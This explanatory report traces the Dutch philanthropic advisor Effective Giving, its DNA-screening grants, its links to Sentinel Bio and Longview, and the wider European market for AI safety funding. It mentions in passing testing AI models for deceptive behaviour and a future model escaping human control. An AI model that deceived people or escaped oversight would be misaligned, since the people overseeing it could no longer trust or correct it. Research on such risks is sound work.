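# Effective Giving: the Dutch philanthropic advisor and its part in funding AI safety

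## What Effective Giving is and where it came from

Effective Giving is a non-profit organisation in Amsterdam that advises wealthy people on how to give their money away. It works within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most. In a late 2022 job advertisement, Effective Giving described itself as both an adviser and a grantmaker, and as one of only a handful of grantmakers concerned mainly with "safeguarding future generations". It had staff in Europe, the United States and Asia, and reported more than $30 million in grants for 2021. Most of that went to biosecurity, which is work to prevent or contain dangerous outbreaks, including those caused by misuse of biotechnology.

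Donors with this concern for the future tend to worry about a few possible catastrophes, usually including advanced AI. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of its early money came from private donors, so an adviser to such donors can matter to the field without doing research. The 2022 advertisement does not mention AI, but it was for a biosecurity post, so the omission is only weak evidence about the rest of the organisation's work.

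### Advice for wealthy donors

A philanthropic advisor helps donors decide where to give, whether or not the money passes through the advisor's own accounts. The usual case for hiring one appears in *A donor's biggest decision use regrantors*, an essay on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The essay argues that someone about to give a large sum is "usually not" likelier to spot and vet a good opportunity in their spare time than a professional who does it all day.

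The essay is less favorable to advisors in particular, and favors funds that pool money from many donors and choose the grants. Small donors can use these funds too, and one-on-one advice takes professional time. The objection about time seems right for a client giving ten thousand euros, but it is much weaker for one giving ten million, because even a month of an advisor's work costs little compared with the gift. Effective Giving's advertisement mentions "ambitious philanthropists" without naming any, and the sums it reports suggest clients at the upper end of that range.

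Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, is a public example of this type of donor. He signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of what they own. May (2019), in *Britain's youngest self-made billionaire joins the Giving Pledge*, reported that he was the first signatory to devote his pledge exclusively to humanity's long-term future. Delo, then 35, planned to fund work on threats including nuclear war, extreme climate change and engineered pandemics. Few people could judge proposals in all of those fields, and helping donors do so is roughly what an advisor does. None of the sources found identifies Delo as a client of Effective Giving.

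### Founding, legal form and people

The earliest date Effective Giving gives for its own work is 2018. According to the advertisement, it had since then "established proof of concept", built a network among grantees and donors, and put together an international team. The notes to Hear This Idea's *Jassi Pannu and Joshua Monrad on Pandemic Preparedness*, a podcast episode from October 2022, give the same date. But those notes announce that Effective Giving is hiring, in nearly the same words as the advertisement, so they are better read as a reprint of the organisation's own statement than as independent confirmation. Neither text uses the word "founded". An organisation can exist on paper for some years before it begins the work it later counts as its record, so it is safest to treat 2018 as the year by which Effective Giving was active.

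Its legal form is almost as poorly documented. *Effective Giving (organization)*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, describes it as a non-profit that helps donors explore giving strategies "backed by evidence and research", but does not specify whether it is a foundation (*stichting*) or an association (*vereniging*), both of which are possible for a Dutch non-profit. ANBI documents would normally help, since organisations with this Dutch public-benefit tax status must publish their board members, policy plan and accounts. A search for such documents, and for the names of the founders, first backers and current director, found nothing that settled any of these points.

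Kellie Liket wrote a doctorate at Erasmus University Rotterdam arguing that "doing good" does not by itself solve social problems. The university's business school, Rotterdam School of Management, reported the research under the headline *Effect gift aan goed doel vaak onduidelijk* ("Effect of gift to charity often unclear"). A donor persuaded by that finding would have reason to want the kind of advice Effective Giving gives. Whether Liket had any part in setting up Effective Giving remains unconfirmed.

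The advertisement describes a flat structure and a "small, tight-knit" team, and lists four core values: altruism, impartiality, conscientiousness and self-love. Impartiality, here meaning openness about who deserves help, is a central idea of effective altruism. The job could be based in Amsterdam or Oxford, or done remotely, and the salary started at €50,000. The only staff member the advertisement names is Joshua Monrad, the officer in charge of the biosecurity programme.

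Monrad, who is Danish, told Hear This Idea that he spent almost all his time on that job, alongside a part-time research post at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In an undated profile on a mirror of the EA Forum, under the name Joshua TM, he describes himself as co-leading the biosecurity grantmaking, so he shared the role at some point. By June 2026 the Institute for Progress' *Joshua Monrad* listed him as a co-founder of Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and a biosecurity adviser to the OpenAI Foundation. Sentinel Bio's chief executive is another co-founder, who came from the vaccine maker Novavax, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi*. The available biographies do not establish whether the fund grew out of Effective Giving's biosecurity programme or whether Monrad left and helped start it separately.

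### Natalie Cargill and Longview Philanthropy

Effective Giving probably also has a British offshoot. The evidence is an undated EA Forum comment by Natalie Cargill, the founder of Longview Philanthropy, a London organisation that advises major donors. Writing as "we" on behalf of Effective Giving, Cargill explained how it used research in advising some donors. She was also choosing potential grants for the EA Animal Welfare Fund, a pooled fund for animal causes, and said this work was separate from Effective Giving.

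One of the research sources Cargill mentions in the comment is ACE (Animal Charity Evaluators), which assesses charities that help animals, so at least some of the donors she had in mind were presumably interested in animal welfare. This suggests that Effective Giving's work was broader then than in the 2022 advertisement, which emphasised future generations and global catastrophes. It also fits the EA Forum's broad description of an organisation that helps donors find good strategies, whatever their cause.

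Natalie Cargill's staff biography at Longview Philanthropy doesn't mention Effective Giving, although her own comment places her there. According to the biography, she was a barrister at Serjeants' Inn Chambers in London and worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council before founding Longview. The simplest explanation is that Longview is the later name of a British branch of Effective Giving, in which case she would have had no reason to list the two as separate jobs. It is also possible that she worked briefly for the Amsterdam organisation, left to found Longview as a new organisation, and omitted the earlier job from a short biography.

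The first explanation seems more likely, partly because the two organisations offered very similar services. In another version of the biography, she works with philanthropists individually "to plan and execute their giving plans", which closely matches what Effective Giving does. But no source found confirms that Longview was formerly Effective Giving UK, or gives a date for a name change.

Whatever their origin, Effective Giving and Longview appear to have been separate organisations by the early 2020s. In late 2022, Effective Giving advertised its own posts in Oxford without mentioning Longview. The EA Forum entry *Longview Philanthropy* places Longview in London, with legal entities in Britain and the United States. It lists Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and several individuals among those who paid Longview's running costs. The list does not name Effective Giving, but it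 ends with unnamed "private philanthropists and foundations", so it does not rule out some support from Effective Giving.

An AI safety grant that Longview recommended is evidence of Longview's part in funding the field. Crediting it to Effective Giving would require some sign that the Dutch organisation chose the recipient or advised the donor. The two may once have shared a name, but neither that nor a common founder or early colleague is enough.

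### Organisations with similar names

Effective Giving shares its name with a practice: people in effective altruism use "effective giving" to mean choosing donations based on evidence of how much good they will do. A search for the organisation therefore mostly turns up pages about the practice. The EA Forum's editors renamed the organisation's entry "Effective Giving (organization)" to distinguish it from their tag for the practice, according to the Forum's edit history.

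Grantmakers use the phrase in the general sense too. *Effective Giving & Careers*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a programme that supports groups encouraging people to put their careers and donations to better use. Its "effective giving" grants go to organisations that promote the practice, and the phrase there does not refer to the Amsterdam advisor. Effective giving requires no minimum gift and no particular account, so a person who sends fifty euros to a carefully chosen malaria charity is practising it.

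Doneer Effectief ("donate effectively") is easier to mistake for Effective Giving because it is also in Amsterdam and draws on effective altruism. It is a donation platform for the general public. It recommends charities based on independent scientific reviews, according to the University of Amsterdam's *These charities make the most of every euro you donate* (2025).

The platform's legal name is Stichting Effectief Doneren. Endaoment's *Stichting Effectief Doneren* gives its stated aims, which include selecting charities on the principles of effective altruism, advising people and organisations that want to support them, and passing donations on. Both organisations therefore give advice, and they differ more in who their donors are and what those donors are choosing between. A visitor to Doneer Effectief picks from a published list. According to Benevity's *Stichting Effectief Doneren*,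 the advice is free and the whole donation goes to the charity the donor picks. Outside funding helps make this possible. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $836,000 over two years for the platform's general support.

The causes differ as well. For the December 2025 giving season, the University of Amsterdam announced three recommended charities that Paul Smeets, a professor of philanthropy there, had identified in research with Doneer Effectief. They were Nutrition International, the climate organisation Future Cleantech Architects, and the Animal Welfare Observatory, none of which is a biosecurity or AI safety organisation.

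A Belgian platform has an even more similar name, Effectief Geven, which is Dutch for "effective giving". It planned to launch with the same list of charities as Doneer Effectief and to use that organisation's donation system, so its money also comes from the public and goes to charities on a published list. In Dutch, "effectief geven" may therefore mean the Belgian platform or the practice, and only sometimes the advisor in Amsterdam.

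## How its advice becomes grants, and which grants can be traced

Effective Giving advises its clients in private, whereas the charities Doneer Effectief recommends are public. Outsiders therefore mostly have to trace grants through the organisations that acknowledge Effective Giving's money. How much this reveals depends on the route the money took.

### Three routes for a donor's money

The simplest route is a grant recommendation, in which an advisor suggests that a donor fund a named organisation. If the donor agrees, they pay the recipient directly. The recipient may then name the donor in its accounts but has no reason to name the advisor. In regranting, the donor pays the intermediary, which chooses the recipients and appears as the funder. A pooled fund does this with the combined money of several donors, so nobody can tell whose money paid for which grant.

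Effective Giving has certainly worked as an advisor, as Cargill's comment shows. It also seems to have regranted money. Its 2022 advertisement describes it as a grantmaker, and at least one scientific paper credits Effective Giving, rather than a client, as the funder. There is less reason to think it ran a pooled fund, since neither the advertisement nor the staff members' comments mention one, though a grantmaker with several clients could easily have mixed their money.

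The same texts do not name a client or explain who pays for the advice. This matters because an advisor has some reason to tell clients what they want to hear if it depends on their fees, or to share a foundation's priorities if it depends on the foundation's money. Foundations pay for this kind of advice elsewhere, as Open Philanthropy has done at Longview.

### The DNA screening grants

Only one gift from Effective Giving has been traced to a recipient, and it paid for research on screening orders of synthetic DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) acknowledges financial support from Effective Giving to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and to SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on defences against pandemics, but does not give the amount or the year.

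Effective Giving probably paid SecureBio between 2022 and March 2024, when the paper appeared. According to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, SecureBio was still just a framework for dealing with engineered threats when Ben Mueller, its chief operating officer, joined around January 2022. Effective Giving could have paid MIT earlier.

The system, SecureDNA, screens orders for custom DNA. Laboratories buy this DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus the same way. SecureDNA's software runs at the supplier, where it breaks each order into short subsequences and scrambles them cryptographically with the help of several key servers. A central database can then check them against known hazards without exposing the customer's order. The supplier gets back "accepted", "alert" or "denied". A laboratory with permission to work on a listed pathogen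 can attach a signed exemption from its biosafety officer.

The later journal version of *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* includes a test on more than 150,000 genes and shorter DNA strands that customers ordered. Without exemptions, the system would have denied 0.272% of the genes. Thirty of the denials were false alarms, all involving virus strains or mutants missing from GenBank, the public database of genetic sequences. The researchers found no controlled sequence that the system let through.

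Suppliers use the service for free, and the researchers estimate server costs at $15,000 to $30,000 a year, so donors' money matters mainly for building the system. The team also refused government funds to stay neutral between countries, which made private gifts more valuable than in a field where a government could have funded the work. However, it is impossible to tell how much of the work depended on Effective Giving without knowing how much it contributed.

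### Borrowed research

Open Philanthropy funded MIT and SecureBio for the same project. The overlap may be a coincidence, or it may reflect Effective Giving's use of other funders' research. Cargill wrote that Effective Giving drew on the work of Open Philanthropy and ACE when advising some donors. This makes sense for a small team, because Open Philanthropy could keep specialists on a cause for years, and repeating their work for each new client would waste the client's time.

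The drawback is that a client may mistake a repeated recommendation for an independent one. SecureBio's case shows how this can happen. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended SecureBio when it published a guide for philanthropists on catastrophic biological risks. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* names two outside reviewers of the guide, Monrad for Effective Giving and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for Open Philanthropy. Both reviewers' employers funded SecureBio at some point before the screening paper appeared. SoGive, another advisor to major donors, then approached SecureBio because it had seen Founders Pledge's recommendation.

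A donor who consulted all four organisations would have heard closer to one or two independent judgements than four. The judgement may still have been right. Few groups worked on the problem, so competent advisors would probably have chosen some of the same names anyway, and an organisation that reviewed a guide did not necessarily endorse every recommendation in it. But the number of advisors who favour a charity is weak evidence of its quality unless they reached their views separately.

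### Why reported totals can mislead

Overlapping roles can also lead to double counting. For example, if a donor gives €2 million to a charity through a fund, on an advisor's recommendation, the advisor may report €2 million of "money moved", meaning gifts it says it influenced, and the fund may also report €2 million. Both figures are defensible, but adding them gives €4 million, twice what the charity received.

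Suppose also that the donor would have given this charity €0.5 million anyway. The advice then caused at most €1.5 million of the gift, and less if the fund also helped persuade the donor. If the donor would otherwise have given that €1.5 million to a charity almost as good, the advice did much less good than €1.5 million in new donations would have.

Some grants appear in more than one record. In November 2024 the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub received $34,653 for a biosecurity course and club events. The grant appears both in the list kept by Open Philanthropy, the advisor, and in the *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, a foundation that took its advice. Adding the two lists would count the grant twice, as $69,306. Readers can spot this duplicate because the title, month and amount match, but they cannot check private gifts this way.

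Effective Giving reported more than $30 million in grants for 2021. The advertisement that gives this figure doesn't separate what Effective Giving paid out from what its clients paid on its advice, and another funder may have counted some of the same gifts. Most of the money went to biosecurity, so that programme accounted for more than $15 million that year. Its only recipients identified so far are MIT and SecureBio, and their grants may date from other years.

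### Monrad and Sentinel Bio

The grants are easier to trace from 2024, when Monrad helped start Sentinel Bio. That June, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, listed Sentinel among the founding signatories of an agreement to build biosecurity into research funding. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) called Sentinel a new fund "launching soon". EQL Tech's *Chief Operating Officer* (2026), a recruitment advertisement, said Sentinel had raised nearly $40 million, had funded more than 70 grants, special projects and new organisations, and aimed to deploy more than $100 million by 2030.

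Several details suggest that Sentinel grew out of Effective Giving's biosecurity programme, though no document found confirms it. Monrad was still reviewing Founders Pledge's guide as Effective Giving's representative shortly before Sentinel appeared, probably in 2023 or January 2024. Sentinel Bio's home page lists its team and advisers as based in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore, a spread much like Effective Giving's. It also says that Sentinel works with "ambitious philanthropists", a phrase Effective Giving used in 2022.

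The most likely explanation is that much of the programme, including some of its donors, moved to Sentinel. However, the evidence would look similar if Sentinel were a new fund that had only hired one of Effective Giving's grantmakers and approached some of the same donors. Neither Sentinel's home page nor the Hertz Foundation biography of Sentinel's chief executive, Claire Qureshi, mentions Effective Giving. Sentinel's grants therefore show what Monrad's line of work became, but do not count towards Effective Giving's total.

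Sentinel is a pooled fund with donors on three continents, who have no influence over its research or grants. It sometimes also advises donors. In a November 2024 notice preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, Sentinel says it advised an "external donor" to give $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats.

Two other grants went to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* dates them to September 2024 and September 2025. Effective Giving is not on that list, but the list covers only gifts of $70,000 or more, and a client who followed Effective Giving's advice would appear under their own name.

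These are the grants with an identified recipient:

| Source of the money | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Giving | MIT and SecureBio | Unknown | By March 2024 | Screening of DNA orders |
| Sentinel Bio | Epoch AI | $80,000 | September 2024 | Tracking biological AI models |
| Donor advised by Sentinel Bio | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $1,076,000 | November 2024 | General support |
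| Sentinel Bio | Epoch AI | $85,000 | September 2025 | Tracking biological AI models |

The table has no row for donors advised by Effective Giving because the search found no gift that could be matched to its advice.

### Does biological risk from AI count as AI safety?

None of these grants paid for work on keeping AI systems honest or under human control, or for AI governance in general. If AI safety means only these kinds of work, the documented total is zero for both Effective Giving and Sentinel. The total changes if the term also covers AI-enabled biological risk, the danger that AI will help someone make or spread a pathogen.

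Parts of the field already treat some biosecurity work as AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, works with the AI Safety Fund. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, this work supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether advanced models could help malicious people do dangerous virology. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a 2026 Sentinel vacancy for an AI and biosecurity grantmaker under both biosecurity and AI safety.

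Coefficient Giving keeps one fund for transformative AI and another for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Separate budgets prevent double counting, but they are not proof of what the work is about, since a large funder may divide its staff by expertise.

One way to decide whether a grant counts as AI safety funding is to ask whether its project would still have a point if AI did not exist. The project funded by the Epoch AI grants would not, because it was a survey of AI models used in biology. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports that fewer than 3% of the models in its dataset had any safeguards against misuse, such as filtered training data or access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The survey has since grown to 1,196 models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Preventing harm from such models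 fits the ordinary definition of AI safety, so on this test the documented total is $165,000, all from Sentinel.

DNA screening would be worth having even without AI, but one could still count it as AI safety work, because a person who gets instructions from a chatbot needs physical DNA to act on them. Effective Giving's grants to MIT and SecureBio would then belong in the total, but they would add an unknown amount. The SecureDNA researchers also expect AI protein-design tools to gradually weaken screening, because a newly designed sequence may not resemble anything in the database. They suggest controlling access to these tools and logging the dangerous designs.

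The Johns Hopkins grant is harder to classify because general support can pay for almost anything the centre does. Including all of it would raise the total to $1,241,000, which seems too high given the centre's broad remit.

These totals probably all understate Sentinel's part, because they cover three gifts and Sentinel has backed more than 70 projects, which EQL Tech describes as focused on "safeguarding AI-enabled biology and DNA synthesis". Sentinel also leads research at MATS, a training programme best known for AI safety. MATS's *Janika Schmitt* describes a project on controlling access to cloud laboratories, pathogen collections and second-hand equipment, with results that will shape Sentinel's grants. The project may be useful against AI-assisted attackers, but like DNA screening, it would make sense even if no attackers used AI.

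### Private advice and public scrutiny

More than $15 million was given for biosecurity in one year, with almost no public account of where it went. This illustrates the usual complaint about private advisors, that they can steer a young field while outsiders cannot check their reasoning or find out which proposals they turned down. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Advising Philanthropists* calls advisors one of the "lesser-known and understood" parts of the social change world and says they deserve more attention. This also matters to grant applicants, since some would refuse money from certain sources if they knew where it came from.

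Monrad has some sympathy with the complaint. Posting as Joshua TM, he wrote that he generally supported more transparency across effective altruist philanthropy. He praised EA Funds, a group of pooled funds, for their flexibility, but thought they would benefit from the scrutiny and outside input that public reports allow. The same argument seems to apply to Effective Giving.

Donors have reasons to stay anonymous. A known millionaire gets a stream of requests for money, and some donors think publicity spoils a gift. Politics can also matter. One funder of the SecureDNA research was an anonymous philanthropist from mainland China, and although the paper doesn't explain the anonymity, it is easy to imagine political reasons for it. In biosecurity, there is also a risk in publishing details, because a full account of weak points could help an attacker. Epoch AI shares its detailed data on model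 safeguards only on request for that reason.

These reasons justify withholding some facts, but not all. In the Johns Hopkins case, Sentinel published the recipient, amount, month and purpose but kept the donor's name private. Effective Giving could presumably have done the same for most of its 2021 grants. SoGive publishes the call notes it expects to interest readers most, which is a weaker compromise because the advisor still decides what the public sees.

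The donor's name matters most when the donor has a stake in the outcome. For example, someone with a large holding in an AI company might fund research on how governments should regulate AI, and readers of that research would want to know. Sentinel's rule against donor influence is a reasonable safeguard for pooled money. It offers much less protection when a donor gives on an advisor's recommendation, because the donor makes the final decision. Advisors can also have ties, but those are easier to disclose. The Institute for Progress lists Monrad's post with the OpenAI Foundation next to his role at Sentinel, so readers of his policy work can consider both.

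## Its place among European funders

European groups seeking AI safety funding can approach several larger funders, most of which disclose more than Effective Giving does. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for applicants and donors, profiled thirteen funders in its November edition. Effective Giving and Founders Pledge were not among them, so an applicant who relied on the guide would not learn that Effective Giving exists. Many of the guide's figures are best guesses from public information, so it could easily miss a private advisor.

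### The main funders compared

Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient publishes a grants database, but Manifund found large omissions, including a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new AI safety research organisation.

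Longview has 37 staff, recommends grants to donors who give at least $1 million a year, and runs its own funds. Manifund puts Longview's 2025 AI giving at $60 million. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that Longview's own running total for AI had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The increase of $177 million in about six months is nearly as much as the $200 million Longview had aimed to move in all of 2026.

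Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation, after which Longview recommends a grant only if at least two of its staff think the opportunity is exceptional. Donors then get a written report with numerical predictions and the best case against the grant. The public sees much less. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* says that this private fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but Longview offers the full report only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

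Even a friendly evaluator had limited access to information about Longview's grants. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, started a fund in 2022 and asked Longview to choose its grants. A year later, Townsend (2023) reviewed the fund in *Evaluation report*, judged the process sound and recommended the fund to donors. But the review covered only some of the grants in detail, and the papers on some of those left out sensitive information.

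Longview is also less focused on Europe than its London origins suggest. According to its 2026 job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, American AI policy is one of its main priorities, and it wanted to hire up to three more people to work on it. Its *About* page lists one programme officer whose subjects include AI governance in "middle powers", countries with less weight in AI than the United States or China. European policy presumably falls to that officer, who also covers two other subjects.

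The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, is a closer fit. One of its aims is to build up AI safety and governance work in Europe, and its grantees include the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI. An early recruitment page, Escape the City's *Astralis Foundation*, described it as led by an unnamed "major European philanthropist". A pilot of its pooled fund then raised $5.8 million from five donors for 11 organisations, according to Astralis Foundation's *AI Governance Fund Lead*.

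By November 2026 Astralis had well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It said in August that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million. "Mobilized" may include pledges as well as grants already paid, so the figure is hard to compare with Coefficient's.

Founders Pledge raises money from the entrepreneurs it advises and runs a fund to reduce global catastrophic risks. The search found no figure for its total giving on AI.

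| Funder | Source of money | Role | Money for AI | Openness about grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Giving | Private clients, unnamed | Advisor and grantmaker | No grant found | No grant list found |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors | Advisor with its own funds | $60 million in 2025 | Some totals; detailed reports for donors |
| Founders Pledge | Entrepreneurs | Advisor with its own fund | No total found | Publishes research and recommendations |
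| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Pooled fund | About $100 million planned for 2026 | Names some grantees; no totals on its site |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | Grantmaker and advisor | $351 million in 2025 | Grants database, with gaps |

A small group without contacts would struggle to approach most of these funders. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Longview had no open call for proposals in November 2026. Coefficient had several, including one that offered founders of new AI safety organisations $200,000 or more. Coefficient, though American, may therefore be the easiest of the larger funders for a European newcomer to approach.

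### Other European money

Dutch money also reaches AI policy without any known involvement by Effective Giving. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, got its seed funding from its Dutch co-founder Steven Schuurman's Dreamery Foundation and from the Tanka Foundation. According to the centre's *Funding principles*, this money covers its baseline costs for five years. The centre also works on neurotechnology and deliberate climate interventions, so only part of the seed money can count as AI funding.

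The centre takes no money from political parties and no primary funding from governments or companies. It also discloses that Dreamery has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands and Germany and at the European level. Some readers will hold that against the centre, but the disclosure lets them take it into account when they read its work on European law.

Money for particular programmes comes from further afield. In October 2025 the Centre for Future Generations listed seven such funders, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors. Effective Giving was not on the list. Some of the listed funders are intermediaries, so a published list doesn't always identify the original donor.

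Germany has a clearer example of a named donor, the technology investor Jan Beckers. In September 2026 he committed €50 million over three to seven years to an AI safety fund at the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin, which he had co-founded with his sister Lisa. That is about €7 million to €17 million a year. Applicants can send a proposal of one to three pages at any time, and the foundation aims to give a first response within 21 days. Its earlier grantees include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

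Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is probably bigger than Effective Giving. It planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, though that includes animal welfare and other causes. Within AI, it concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced ones, so a group working on European regulation may not fit its priorities.

### Funding for rights and accountability

The European AI & Society Fund also funds AI policy work, but to address different harms. Eighteen partners had pledged it €10 million, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, and it had supported civil society groups across 27 countries. These groups have defended legal protections against discrimination, social scoring and some uses of biometric data. More than half of the groups it funds are social and environmental justice organisations, according to its *Annual report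 2025*.

The European AI & Society Fund's grants are small by the standards of Coefficient or Longview. Its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* describes two-year renewals that average about €64,000 a year for each group. The money pays for work such as exposing harm from AI systems and defending the safeguards in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

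AI safety funders also care about the AI Act, but usually because of its requirements for the most advanced models. A group that wants regulators to get more information from AI companies could honestly seek money from either kind of funder. A group studying whether a future model might escape human control would find it harder to get money from the European AI & Society Fund, whose partners want AI to serve "people, society and planet" and prioritize present harms. The fund's €10 million therefore does little to fill funding gaps in research on catastrophic risks.

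### The argument for more funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving argues for bringing new donors into the field. One of its premises is that people judge policy groups partly by who funds them. It argues that a group's sources of money affect its position and influence, so one donor's money cannot simply replace another's. This is much less of a problem for a charity that hands out mosquito nets.

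Coefficient has since acted on this belief. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Astralis likewise refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. People who work with officials evidently expect them to listen more to groups with suitable funders, though neither rule proves that they do.

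Coefficient argues that a group working on European policy benefits from "identifiably European funders", just as a right-of-centre American group benefits from right-of-centre ones. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of a European group that lost influence because of American money. American funders already support European policy work, though European donors might make it more credible. In January 2025, for example, Good Ventures gave Training for Good $461,069 for operating costs and a fellowship in EU technology policy.

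Many of Coefficient's main grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single funder. Suppose a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised €300,000 elsewhere. It can accept up to €300,000 from Good Ventures. If a new donor gives €100,000, the group can accept another €100,000 from Good Ventures, so its budget can grow by twice the gift. Coefficient calls this an implicit match. But Good Ventures could have spent the extra €100,000 on something else, so the match is worth only the difference in value between the two uses, which may be much less than €100,000.

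New donors can also fund things that Good Ventures won't. Coefficient gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but are a poor fit for Good Ventures. Other donors may also notice what Coefficient misses. Coefficient says it was slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research and was glad that AISTOF was already funding some of it.

Coefficient argues that these conditions together usually let it offer outside donors opportunities that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Marginal grants are the last ones Good Ventures would choose to make, and they are normally worse than its average grant, so the estimate does not mean that a typical outside gift does 2 to 5 times as much good as a typical gift from Good Ventures. The article gives no calculation for the range, so outsiders have to take it largely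 on trust.

The estimate dates from October 2025, and Coefficient's AI commitments have roughly tripled since then. The advantage for outside donors may now be larger if Coefficient grew by accepting weaker proposals, since its marginal grants would be worse, but it may be unchanged if Coefficient found many more good projects.

A general shortage of money is a weaker reason to recruit AI safety donors than it was. Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient alone expected to commit more than that in 2026, so dependence on one funder has probably become a stronger reason to recruit others.

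Coefficient stands to gain from the argument, although the article also refers donors to Longview and AISTOF. By October 2025 Coefficient was advising more than 20 donors on AI safety, and it invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that in 2025 it had directed more than $200 million, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures. A European who wants advice on AI grants can therefore get it from the field's largest funder without going through Effective Giving.

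### What Effective Giving could add

Effective Giving seems well placed to supply European money because it works from Amsterdam with rich private donors. But it does not name them, and no source found shows that they are mostly European. A think tank in Brussels gains little publicly from a European donor it cannot name. If the money passed through Effective Giving's own accounts, the think tank could name an Amsterdam non-profit as its funder, but anyone suspicious would then ask whose money it was.

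Anonymity does less harm in other cases. A group that wants less than half its budget to come from Good Ventures can count an unnamed donor's gift towards the rest. Technical researchers also need a politically suitable funder less than lobbyists do. Clients who want to help a policy group can agree to be named, as Beckers did.

Independent judgement is harder to supply than money. When Effective Giving advises a client using research by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the client adds money but does little to correct Coefficient's mistakes. Longview has a milder version of the same problem. Coefficient praises it for advising donors independently but has paid part of its running costs, and Townsend saw signs that Longview exchanged reasoning and agreed on grant sizes with other funders. This coordination is sensible because it stops funders from accidentally paying for the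 same thing, but it also makes them more likely to overlook the same project.

The search found no good AI safety group that Effective Giving backed after Coefficient had turned it down or overlooked it, which would be the best evidence of independence. But an advisor can be useful even if it shares all of Coefficient's views, because Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its work. Someone in Amsterdam with a few free weeks could vet a small Dutch or Belgian group that Coefficient's staff would never have time to assess. Astralis already has twelve people and a programme for Europe, so Effective Giving would also need to find groups that Astralis misses.
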